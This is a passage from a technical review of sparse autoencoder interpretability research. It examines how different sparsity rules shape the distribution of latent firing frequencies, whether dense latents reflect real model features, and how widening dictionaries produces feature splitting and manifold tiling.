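Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison is less open to this objection, because few latents were dead in their TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens and counted firings over about 10 million tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more frequent latents, meaning ones that fire on more than 10% of tokens, than Gated SAEs did. JumpReLU had about as many as TopK, or fewer. Frequent latents always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents. But 78 such latents would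 together account for more than 7.8 firings per token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

At a cutoff of 1 in 100, however, Gated SAEs had about as many latents above the cutoff as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the best reconstructions. This comparison matches SAEs by how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction, not by L0. Gated SAEs need a higher L0 to reach the same quality, and that alone would raise their firing frequencies. The higher L0 could explain their extra latents above 1 in 100, but it makes their shortage of latents above 1 in 10 more surprising.

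*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) plotted full histograms of firing frequency for JumpReLU SAEs of six widths on the same model, with an L0 of about 50. Most latents formed one broad hump, but a separate cluster still fired extremely often.

Anthropic suggested that frequent latents are a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage, but this doesn't fit its own table well, because Gated SAEs also reduce shrinkage and had the fewest latents that fired on more than 1 in 100 tokens. A more likely explanation is that the L1 penalty used to train Gated SAEs suppresses frequent latents. When a Gated SAE shares weights between its two encoder parts, it computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, so the main difference is the training loss. An L1 penalty is large for a latent that fires strongly on many tokens, whereas an L0 penalty counts strong and weak activations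 equally. Training a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and changing nothing else would test this explanation.

These comparisons leave out BatchTopK because Bussmann and colleagues measured how many latents fire on each token, not how often each latent fires. On GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 32 and between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, BatchTopK mostly reconstructed activations better than TopK. Since both have the same L0, their mean firing frequency is the same at each width, so the improvement must come from latents firing on more suitable tokens or learning better directions. Either could leave the histogram of firing frequencies almost unchanged.

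Matching L0 doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between sparsity rules. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong features. If the best L0 differs between rules, one SAE may be further from its best L0 than another SAE with the same L0.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the model

The number of active latents can stay fixed while the method of choosing them changes. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, modified TopK to prefer latents that affect the language model's predictions. Their gradient-aware SAE ranks latents by

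$$z_i\left(1+\beta\,\left|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}\right|\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's prediction loss. The gradient estimates how much that loss would change if the activation vector moved along the latent's decoder direction. Typical values were around 2 in 100,000, and β was 100,000, so the factor in brackets was about 3 on average. A latent with a small input could therefore rank above one with a larger input but less influence.

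The paper compares this SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and an end-to-end SAE, which trains on the language model's output instead of on reconstruction error. All three used GPT-2 small and an L0 of 32.

| SAE | Median firing frequency | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aware | 0.24% | 34% |
| TopK | 0.43% | 43% |
| End-to-end | 1.10% | 29% |

Compared with the other SAEs, the gradient-aware SAE tended to have fewer latents that fired more than 1% of the time, but more that fired over 10% of the time. Its firings were thus less evenly distributed across latents, with a lower median firing rate.

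The medians are hard to reconcile with an L0 of 32. Elsewhere in the paper, the SAEs have 15,360 latents. At that width, if 71% of the end-to-end SAE's latents were alive and half of those fired on at least 1.10% of tokens, that half alone would produce about 60 firings per token. With an L0 of 32, the median for its live latents could be at most about 0.59%. The TopK median is possible but odd, because it is above the mean of about 0.37% for live latents, and a few very frequent latents normally pull the mean above the median.

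Olmo and colleagues took the frequencies from a sample of latents. The sample may have contained too many frequent ones, or the dictionaries may have been narrower. They also trained the SAEs on only about 14 million tokens and counted a latent as dead after just five batches without firing. The direction of the difference between the gradient-aware and TopK SAEs is plausible, but the exact medians don't reliably show typical frequencies.

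### Penalising frequent latents

An L0 penalty depends only on the mean of the frequency histogram, not its spread. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this to explain why JumpReLU SAEs develop very frequent latents. If such a latent reduces reconstruction error, the L0 penalty does not specifically discourage it, as long as other latents fire less. The same argument applies to TopK.

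They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, as measured on the current batch. The penalty can be written as

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ is the frequency at which the second term equals the first. Slightly increasing a latent's frequency now raises the penalty in proportion to $1+2p_i/p_0$. If $p_0$ is 10%, an extra firing adds 1.02λ to the penalty for a latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000, 3λ for one that fires on 10% of tokens, and 11λ for one that fires on half of them.

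Smith and colleagues kept the linear term because the squared term alone would barely penalise rare latents for firing, while penalising frequent ones heavily. At a fixed mean frequency, minimising the sum of squared frequencies is the same as minimising their variance, so the histogram would lose both ends and cluster around its mean.

The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The combined penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and barely changed the rest of the histogram. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

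The penalty may not improve the dictionary. Smith and colleagues worried that it might just split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. The penalty is indeed lower after such a split. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of 2.0λ. Four latents that divide the same firings equally, without overlap, have a total penalty of 0.8λ and the same L0.

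A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the research notes that describes the penalty. The reader argued that if the language model has properties that are present on most tokens, the latents that represent them should fire often, and splitting those latents would make the SAE less faithful to the model.

Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted the idea for its next collection of SAEs, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December of that year. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained these SAEs on Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Their main penalty aims at a target L0, written $L^*$:

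$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0-L^*\right)^2$$

A second penalty applies to latents that fire very often. In the published histograms, which cover about 51 million tokens, its strong form eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Most latents still fired rarely, and the distribution kept its long tail.

As written, the main penalty squares the difference between the number of active latents on each token and $L^*$. On a token with fewer than $L^*$ active latents, an extra firing therefore lowers the penalty. This resembles TopK, which activates *k* latents even on simple tokens, but the penalty only encourages extra firings and does not require them. Without the second penalty, the main penalty might encourage latents that fire frequently.

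These SAEs also differ from the first Gemma Scope in other ways. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. Latents near the start of the dictionary fired more often than later ones, though not in strict order. Comparing the two collections therefore can't isolate the effect of the frequency penalty. Smith and colleagues' experiment, which used one model, comes closer.

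For SAEs that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues typically trained with BatchTopK and switched to JumpReLU afterwards. They chose a threshold for each latent to match how its activations were distributed during training. This should roughly preserve every latent's firing frequency, which Bussmann and colleagues' single threshold for all latents does not guarantee.

### Setting the frequencies in advance

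Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs fix how often each latent fires. For each latent, they pick the $m_i$ tokens in the batch on which its input is largest, whereas TopK picks the *k* latents with the largest inputs on each token. In the example above, a quota of one token per latent would select the same four firings as JumpReLU.

The quotas follow the curve that Ayonrinde fitted to Gao and colleagues' SAEs, with the exponent set to exactly 1. Ayonrinde first trains the SAE using Mutual Choice (essentially BatchTopK) and extra losses for dead and rarely used latents, then fine-tunes it with the quotas and without the extra losses.

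Feature Choice SAEs had no dead latents and recovered more of the language model's performance than TopK SAEs did at equal sparsity. They have no dead latents because each latent must fire often enough to meet a quota, even if it represents nothing useful. A power law in the resulting histogram would likewise only reflect the curve Ayonrinde used to set the quotas.

The quotas also limit how rare a latent can be. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens, up to 24,576 latents and an average firing frequency of 0.8%, so the rarest latent in the widest SAE must fire on about one and a half tokens per batch, or roughly 1 in 1,000. If its feature occurs on 1 token in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 firings must be on tokens without that feature.

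Much wider dictionaries would need much smaller quotas. Ayonrinde reports that Feature Choice can train SAEs with 34 million latents, none of them dead. If each of those latents fired at least once per batch of 1,536 tokens, L0 would be above 22,000. To keep L0 low, most latents would have to go many batches without firing, and quotas that small would be hard to enforce batch by batch.

### What survives a change of rule

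When different ways of enforcing sparsity produce different histograms for the same model and text, the difference comes from the method. The clearest example is the cluster of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, this cluster appears with TopK and JumpReLU, is much smaller with Gated SAEs, and largely disappears when JumpReLU training includes a frequency penalty. The number of latents above a given frequency also depends on the method. At nearly the same L0, Anthropic's Gated SAE had 14 times as many latents with frequencies above 1 in 1,000 as its L1 SAE.

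*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that when training starts from a different random seed, the individual latents that fire very often change, but together they span nearly the same set of directions. The language model may therefore determine those directions, while the way sparsity is enforced may determine whether a few frequent latents or many rarer ones cover them.

Under every rule that doesn't fix how often each latent fires, most latents fire rarely, and their frequencies spread over several powers of ten. Bloom's L1 SAEs, Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs also share a single broad hump, apart from their most frequent latents. None of these rules requires such a spread, and Ayonrinde's SAEs did worse when every latent had to fire equally often. This is some evidence that the spread reflects the activations, but the SAEs also share the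 same basic encoder and reconstruction error, which could contribute.

The interpretability of a typical latent changes little as well. In 405 ratings collected by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people judged latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to be about equally interpretable. But if fewer than 0.06% of latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, a random sample of 405 would contain at most 0.24 of them on average. A study of this size can't detect a difference in interpretability among these high-frequency latents, whose number depends most on how sparsity is enforced.

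Smith and colleagues therefore weighted each latent's interpretability score by its firing frequency, and the rules' scores then differed. Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0, and the frequency penalty tended to improve JumpReLU's scores. Beyond a certain L0, its scores rose as L0 increased, while those of the other SAEs fell. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

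## Are latents that fire on a large share of tokens errors?

Most papers call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents look suspicious because an SAE is supposed to describe each token with a few specific latents, and one that fires on a third of tokens can hardly be specific. They are also hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that it had often assumed their activations were noise or background.

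Smith and colleagues measured the second problem by having a language model describe each latent from example texts, then use the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other texts. At every level of sparsity, the predictions got worse as firing frequency rose. Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which a small group of dense latents reconstructs the whole activation vector and all the others respond to particular pairs of tokens. The average latent would be easy to interpret, but the SAE would have explained almost nothing. A frequency penalty can remove most dense latents, but removing them is an improvement only if they are errors.

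*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that most latents that fire on a large share of tokens are not errors. It counts a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. The paper examines Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which have about 16,000 latents each, at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, as well as TopK SAEs on the same model and on GPT-2 small. Its counts for layer 25, Gemma's last, imply about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Together, these latents average at least 10 firings per token.

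### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the paper gives each latent a score based on its closest counterpart:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

A latent's score is near 1 if another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, since the product of two cosines near −1 is near 1. Two near-identical latents would also score near 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern also appears in the TopK SAEs, including the one on GPT-2. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, the two latents in such a pair never fire on the same token.

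A pair of opposite latents lets the SAE represent a quantity that varies in both directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a single latent can only push the reconstruction one way from the constant vector **c**. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives opposite pairs from the training objective for a simplified case in which the input activations vary along one line.

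The reasoning is easiest to see with a weak L1 penalty. Let *a* be the position of an activation along the line and *c* the position of the constant. If two opposite latents cover the two sides of *c*, their average total activation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|a-c|$$

This is smallest when *c* is the median of *a*. If *a* is zero on more than half of tokens and positive on the rest, the median is zero and one latent is enough. If *a* is positive on more than half of tokens and varies in strength, the median is positive and a pair of latents gives a smaller value than one.

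Suppose *a* is zero on 20% of tokens and spread evenly between 0 and 10 on the rest. A single latent with *c* at zero has an average activation of 4.0. A pair with *c* at the median, 3.75, has an average total activation of about 2.9. Each latent in the pair fires on about half of tokens, although *a* is above zero on 80%. So the firing frequency of a paired latent depends on where the SAE places its constant and need not match the frequency of anything in the model. This account fits the workshop paper's finding that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's constant vector.

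Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty, but the SAEs in which pairs have been observed use JumpReLU or TopK, which do not penalise large activations. The median may not be the best constant for these SAEs, but they still need two latents to represent a quantity that varies on both sides of the constant.

Anthropic found dense units without such pairs in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million hidden units. This kind of network resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of a model's MLP blocks instead of reconstructing its activations. Anthropic had expected a dictionary this large to split dense units into rarer ones. It had plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest units, including units for content words, newlines and commas. The two with the most opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence could end and one for places where it was unlikely to, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14.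 The pairs therefore seem to come from reconstructing activations with non-negative latents, but dense units also occur in a network trained for a different task.

### Removing the directions and retraining

To find out whether training produces dense latents regardless of the activations, the researchers behind *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* removed the directions that those latents represent and trained again. The experiment used TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and had these steps:

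1. Train an SAE on the ordinary activations and find its dense latents.
2. Take the subspace that they span, meaning every vector that a weighted sum of their directions can produce.
3. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies in this subspace. If $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto the subspace, the new vector is $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x}$.
4. Train a second SAE on the new vectors and measure its firing frequencies.
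5. As a control, choose an equal number of latents that are not dense, remove their subspace from the original activations instead, and train a third SAE.

The second SAE learned almost no dense latents, far fewer than the first SAE or the control. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the ordinary SAEs, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training.

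The second SAE had the same *k* places to fill but did not develop new dense latents, so TopK's need to fill those places on simple tokens does not explain why dense latents form. The control shows that neither retraining alone nor removing an arbitrary subspace of similar size has the same effect, so something in the removed subspace is necessary for dense latents to form.

But the control matches only the number of latents, not the amount of variation removed. At equal strength, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens accounts for 200 times as much squared activation as one that fires on 1 in 1,000, so the dense subspace probably contained far more variance than the control subspace. The experiment would have given the same result if SAEs build dense latents wherever activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation means anything.

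The experiment also covers only the last layer, where dense latents are unusual. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the final two layers. Dense latents in layers 10 to 22 span similar subspaces, but those in the last few layers span quite different ones. The result may hold in the middle of the model, but an experiment on layer 25 can't show that.

### What dense latents respond to

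If dense latents represent something the model uses, we should be able to identify it. The paper uses automated tests to sort these latents into six classes.

| Class | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | a layer 5 latent for the beginnings of sentences | correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text |
| Context-binding | a layer 12 pair that, in one text, separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer | when steering changes the topic of the model's continuation, it does so in the expected direction over 75% of the time |
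| Nullspace | a layer 25 pair that tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is | over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least |
| Alphabet | a layer 25 latent, active on 16% of tokens, linked to next tokens that begin with R | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | a layer 2 latent for words that carry content | being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
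| Principal component | a pair along the direction of greatest variance, with no known meaning | cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

The nullspace pair has the best causal evidence. Before a language model turns its final activation vector into scores for the next token, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the part of the vector that affects the scores and $\mathbf{n}$ a perpendicular part that barely does. With $\mathbf{U}$ as the matrix that produces the scores, they are roughly proportional to

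$$\frac{\mathbf{U}\mathbf{y}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

A longer $\mathbf{n}$ shrinks all the scores, which makes the prediction less certain. If $\mathbf{n}$ is as long as $\mathbf{y}$, the scores are 29% smaller than without it. When the researchers removed the pair's direction, the model's predictions became more certain, as this mechanism implies. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. The model can use this quantity on every token, so there is no reason to expect a sparse representation of it. However, other nullspace latents had little effect on certainty, and their function is unknown.

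The evidence for context-binding is weaker. The researchers gave Gemma a passage, pushed its activations towards one latent of a pair, and asked another language model to judge which latent's text the continuation resembled. For the casino pair, the judge could not tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. The direction may mark whichever topic is active, or, as the paper acknowledges, it may represent a general property that nobody has named.

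The alphabet class shows how arbitrary the 10% cutoff can be. Of the 114 latents in layer 25 that pass the test, only 21 are dense. Others respond to narrower groups, such as next tokens that begin with "br", and fire on about 0.6% of tokens.

The paper reports explaining less than half of dense latents. The proportion varies by layer. In layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of dense latents and alphabet latents another 20%. Principal-component latents have a label but no known meaning, so a labeled latent is not always an explained one. Some of the tests also examine a latent's direction rather than its firing. The position test, for example, projects every activation vector onto the decoder direction, including vectors from tokens on which the latent does not fire. It can show that the direction contains information about position without explaining why the latent fires on a particular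 share of tokens.

### A few directions with very high variance

A rival explanation is that a few directions dominate the reconstruction error. Training would then produce latents that represent those directions and fire on most tokens, even if the directions carried no interesting information. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper from 2025, did find that dense latents align with the main directions of variance.

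In November 2026, Delisle and Tan showed how arbitrary the latents for such a direction can be. Let **v** be the first principal component, which massive activations make dominant. A TopK SAE can represent an amount *a* of **v** with one latent that points along **v**, or with two that lean away from it on opposite sides. If **u** is any direction perpendicular to **v**, let

$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad a\,\mathbf{v} = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\left(\mathbf{d}_+ + \mathbf{d}_-\right)$$

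The parts along **u** cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for any **u** and any angle θ below 90°. TopK does not favor any of these solutions. An L1 penalty favors θ = 0, because the total activation is *a*/cos θ, which is smallest at zero and twice as large at 60°.

Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents per SAE that were partly aligned with **v** and jointly reconstructed it. At most 2.6% of these had a close match in an SAE trained from another random seed, compared with 47–66% of all alive latents. The direction is a property of the model, but which latents cover it depends on the SAE's random seed. This is consistent with the earlier finding that dense latents change between seeds while their subspace stays nearly the same.

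They did not directly report how often these latents fire, but their figures allow an estimate. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B had about 106 latents at least partly aligned with **v**, and about 27 of them were active on an ordinary token, so each fired on about 25% of such tokens on average. GPT-2's SAE had about 67 such latents, and the average was 4.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, such latents fired almost only on the first token of a text. A dominant direction can therefore produce dozens of dense latents, but does not always.

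Alignment with **v** explains few of the dense latents in Gemma-2-2B, the model whose dense latents are best understood. Delisle and Tan found only two latents closely aligned with **v** in that model. This fits *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which assigns one pair of opposite latents to the first principal component. The other dense latents have only a small part of their length in the top five components. Changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove the aligned latents or add many more.

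The rival view is harder to dismiss in a broader form that doesn't depend on the top few components. The nullspace, for instance, holds a large share of the activation vector's length. But a direction can have high variance and also serve a real function. A quantity that the model adjusts on every token will vary more than an equally strong one that is usually absent. There is evidence that the entropy pair has both high variance and a real function. For the unexplained majority, the retraining test shows that the directions matter, but not that the model uses them.

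One way to distinguish the two possible causes would be to rescale the activations so that all directions have similar variance, then count the dense latents. If they disappeared, variance would be the more likely cause. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen activations rescaled this way, but they reported reconstruction error and not firing frequencies.

Some dense latents may instead be blends of many sparse features, a possibility that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* leaves open. *Sparse but Wrong* shows how blends can form, using an artificial dataset with 50 features. The most common feature was present on 34.5% of inputs, and an average of 11 features were active per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature, including the common ones, so a dense latent can correctly represent a single feature. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features together, and the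 latents for common features were the most affected. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same L0, so training favoured the blends.

The retraining test might not detect a dense latent that is just a blend of sparse features. Suppose the latent points along the average of many sparse feature directions. Once that direction is removed, no remaining direction has a positive overlap with all of them, so a new SAE could not rebuild the same blend, even though the model never had a dense feature there.

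## What happens to the distribution when the dictionary is made wider?

By the sum rule, doubling the width of a dictionary at a fixed L0 halves the mean firing frequency, which moves the mean left by 0.3 on the histogram's log10 axis. The shift happens regardless of what the language model contains, so it is not evidence that the wider SAE has found rarer features.

The visible part of the histogram could stay the same only if the added latents never fire and are therefore left out of the plot. A visible shift means that some of the added latents fire, but it doesn't show what they respond to.

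### Shifts in published histograms

He and colleagues called the shift in their wider Llama SAEs expected for this reason. Gao and colleagues saw a similar shift in their TopK SAEs and also called it expected. As they added latents at a fixed *k*, the peak of the histogram moved left, and so did the peak for importance (average squared activation).

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from histograms of firing frequency for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on a one-layer model and grouped by L1 penalty weight. The wider dictionaries had more latents and rarer ones, which the team took as a sign that it had not found all the model's features. Although L0 can vary when only the penalty weight is fixed, a 256-fold increase in width lowers the mean firing frequency unless L0 also rises 256-fold, so rarer latents were almost certain to appear. The conclusion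 may still be right, but it needs evidence about what the rarer latents respond to.

As the dictionary gets wider, the histogram can't keep moving left without changing shape. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with 32 active, the mean firing frequency is about 1 in 524,000. With the illustrative log-normal spread used earlier, the median would be about 1 in 7.4 million, and 45% of latents would fire on fewer than 1 in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues' extra training signal for silent latents starts to apply at about that frequency, so a dictionary trained with it would probably have a narrower histogram, or one with many latents clustered near that frequency.

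### New features, split latents and compositions

Some added latents seem to represent features that the narrower dictionary missed. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the two wider dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes. The narrowest, with about 1 million latents, has no counterpart near them, and its closest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes.

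Other added latents come from feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what one latent covered in the narrower dictionary. The 1-million-latent dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven more specific ones. If the eleven split the original latent's firings equally, without overlap, each would fire one eleventh as often. The histogram would then include eleven rarer latents, even though San Francisco comes up in the text as often as before.

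The growth from one to two to eleven latents is close to the growth in the total number of alive latents, which rises to about 2.7 times and then 11 times the number in the narrowest dictionary. If every latent had split at that rate, none would have been left for earthquakes. However, one hand-picked example can't establish the average rate.

A split is often hard to tell from a discovery by reading the latents' descriptions. He et al. found a latent for Brexit in their wider SAE, while the most similar latent in the narrower ones responds to historical movements in general. They present the Brexit latent as an entirely new feature, but if the general latent fires on text about Brexit, the Brexit latent could equally be a split from it.

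Bricken and colleagues, who named feature splitting, examined it in latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their 512-latent dictionary has one base64 latent. Their 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens. One responds mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes readable text. Two digits in a row would usually form one token, so a token made of digits is unlikely to be followed by another. The split therefore follows a real difference in the model's predictions, even though the smaller dictionary had already found base64. With 16,384 latents, there are many more base64 latents, and one of the wide dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

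Latents can also merge as a dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of images that each show one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour, with two active on each image. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active on each image. If all combinations are equally common, each latent's firing frequency falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 9, although the dictionary is only 1.5 times as wide. L0 halves, so a sparsity constraint favours the nine combinations even when colour and shape are independent.

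These combinations contain no new information, and a better reconstruction doesn't prove that a wider SAE has found new features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having a latent for each one, but it would reveal no structure.

This complicates a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of true features, which narrower dictionaries summarise more coarsely. Whether splitting ever stops may depend on the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple tasks, which limited the number of meaningful features. Dictionary sizes ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sufficient L1 penalty, the measured number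 of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty it kept rising. A very strong penalty suppressed the features altogether.

Splitting also doesn't show that the language model lacks the general feature. Dorrell argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies" because of what it optimises. Even if a model had a single direction for San Francisco and others for its neighbourhoods, a wide enough SAE would still replace the general latent with specific ones.

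### Several latents for one curved feature

Some features have more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, can lie in order around a circle. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of one value to the centre of the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

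An SAE can represent a circular feature in two ways. Suppose the feature is present on 1 token in 1,000. Four latents are enough to reach every point in its plane, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. Two are active at a time, so each fires on about 1 token in 2,000. Alternatively, 24 latents could each cover a short arc, which is called tiling. If two are again active at a time, each fires on about 1 token in 12,000. The total number of firings is the same in both cases, but the second dictionary uses six times as many latents for the feature, and each fires a sixth as often.

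Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs fall between these two solutions. Many latents respond to only part of a concept's range. The SAEs divide some parts more finely than necessary and cover others with several redundant latents. In tests on synthetic data using 512 latents, a small group of latents represented each manifold best when about four latents were active per input. With more active latents, redundant ones fired too. The number of latents a manifold takes up therefore depends on sparsity as well as width.

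### Why the histogram alone can't separate these causes

If firing frequencies follow a power law, discovery and splitting can produce almost the same histogram. Let $p(r)=Cr^{-s}$ be the frequency of the latent at rank $r$, and suppose that a wider SAE splits every latent into two that share its firings equally. The latents at ranks 1 and 2 now come from the old rank 1, those at ranks 3 and 4 from the old rank 2, and so on. The new curve is approximately

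$$p'(r) \approx \tfrac12\,p(r/2) = 2^{\,s-1}\,C\,r^{-s}$$

Splitting gives a power law with the same exponent. If the SAE instead keeps its old latents and finds an equal number of rarer features that continue the same power law, the exponent, width and L0 are the same as after splitting. Together these determine the curve, so the two histograms can differ only among the most frequent latents and by a small change in scale.

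For example, we could double the width of the dictionary that has 131,072 latents, *s* = 1 and an L0 of 32. If this only added rarer features, the old latents would fire about 5% less often, to keep L0 at 32. If it only split latents, two latents that each fire half as often would replace each old one. In either case, about 2,500 latents would fire on more than 1 token in 1,000.

If firing rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a log scale, splitting all latents equally would shift the whole curve left, while discovering new features would add latents mostly on its rare side. This difference could separate the two causes, but the test assumes that the model's features are log-normal, and it would fail if frequent latents split more often than rare ones.

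### How an SAE might allocate its latents

Michaud and colleagues modelled the choice between finding new features and covering known ones more finely. They assume that each latent serves only one feature, and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Real SAEs violate both assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, but the assumptions let the loss separate into one term per feature:

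$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = F$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which feature *i* is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents allocated to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on those tokens.

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction that is either present at a fixed strength or absent. One latent then represents each feature perfectly, and a second latent for the same feature adds nothing. The best dictionary of *F* latents represents the *F* most common features, and a wider dictionary only adds rarer features.

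With manifolds, further latents can keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues assume that

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$$

so α sets how quickly features become rare, and β how quickly the loss falls as a feature gets more latents. An extra latent for feature *i* lowers the total loss by about $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. It follows that

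$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Let *D* be the number of features that the SAE finds. The rarest of them has about one latent, so $n_i=(D/i)^\gamma$. Adding up all the latents gives

$$F = D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

What happens next depends on whether γ is below or above 1.

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1. The sum grows approximately as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, so

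$$D \approx (1-\gamma)\,F$$

The SAE finds a constant number of features per latent, however wide it gets.

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the sum approaches a constant, $\zeta(\gamma)$. Then

$$D \approx \left(\frac{F}{\zeta(\gamma)}\right)^{1/\gamma} \propto F^{\,(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the number of features found per latent falls toward zero as the dictionary gets wider. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological because most of the added latents represent features that were already found.

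With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, γ is 1.25 and the number of features grows as the width to the power 0.8. Solving the equation for *F* gives these values:

| Latents | Features found | Features per 100 latents | Latents on the most common feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 800 | 4.9 | 4,300 |
| 131,072 | 4,000 | 3.1 | 32,000 |
| about 1 million | 20,600 | 2.0 | 246,000 |
| about 34 million | 319,000 | 1.0 | 7.6 million |

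When α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, doubling the width of a very wide dictionary increases the number of features it covers by only 74%, and nearly a quarter of its latents cover the most common feature. Swapping the two exponents brings the SAE closer to one feature for every five latents as the dictionary widens.

A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents covered the manifold. If only one of those fired at a time, each would fire on at most 1 in 97 million tokens on average, and the ten-million-token test would count about 90% or more of them as dead.

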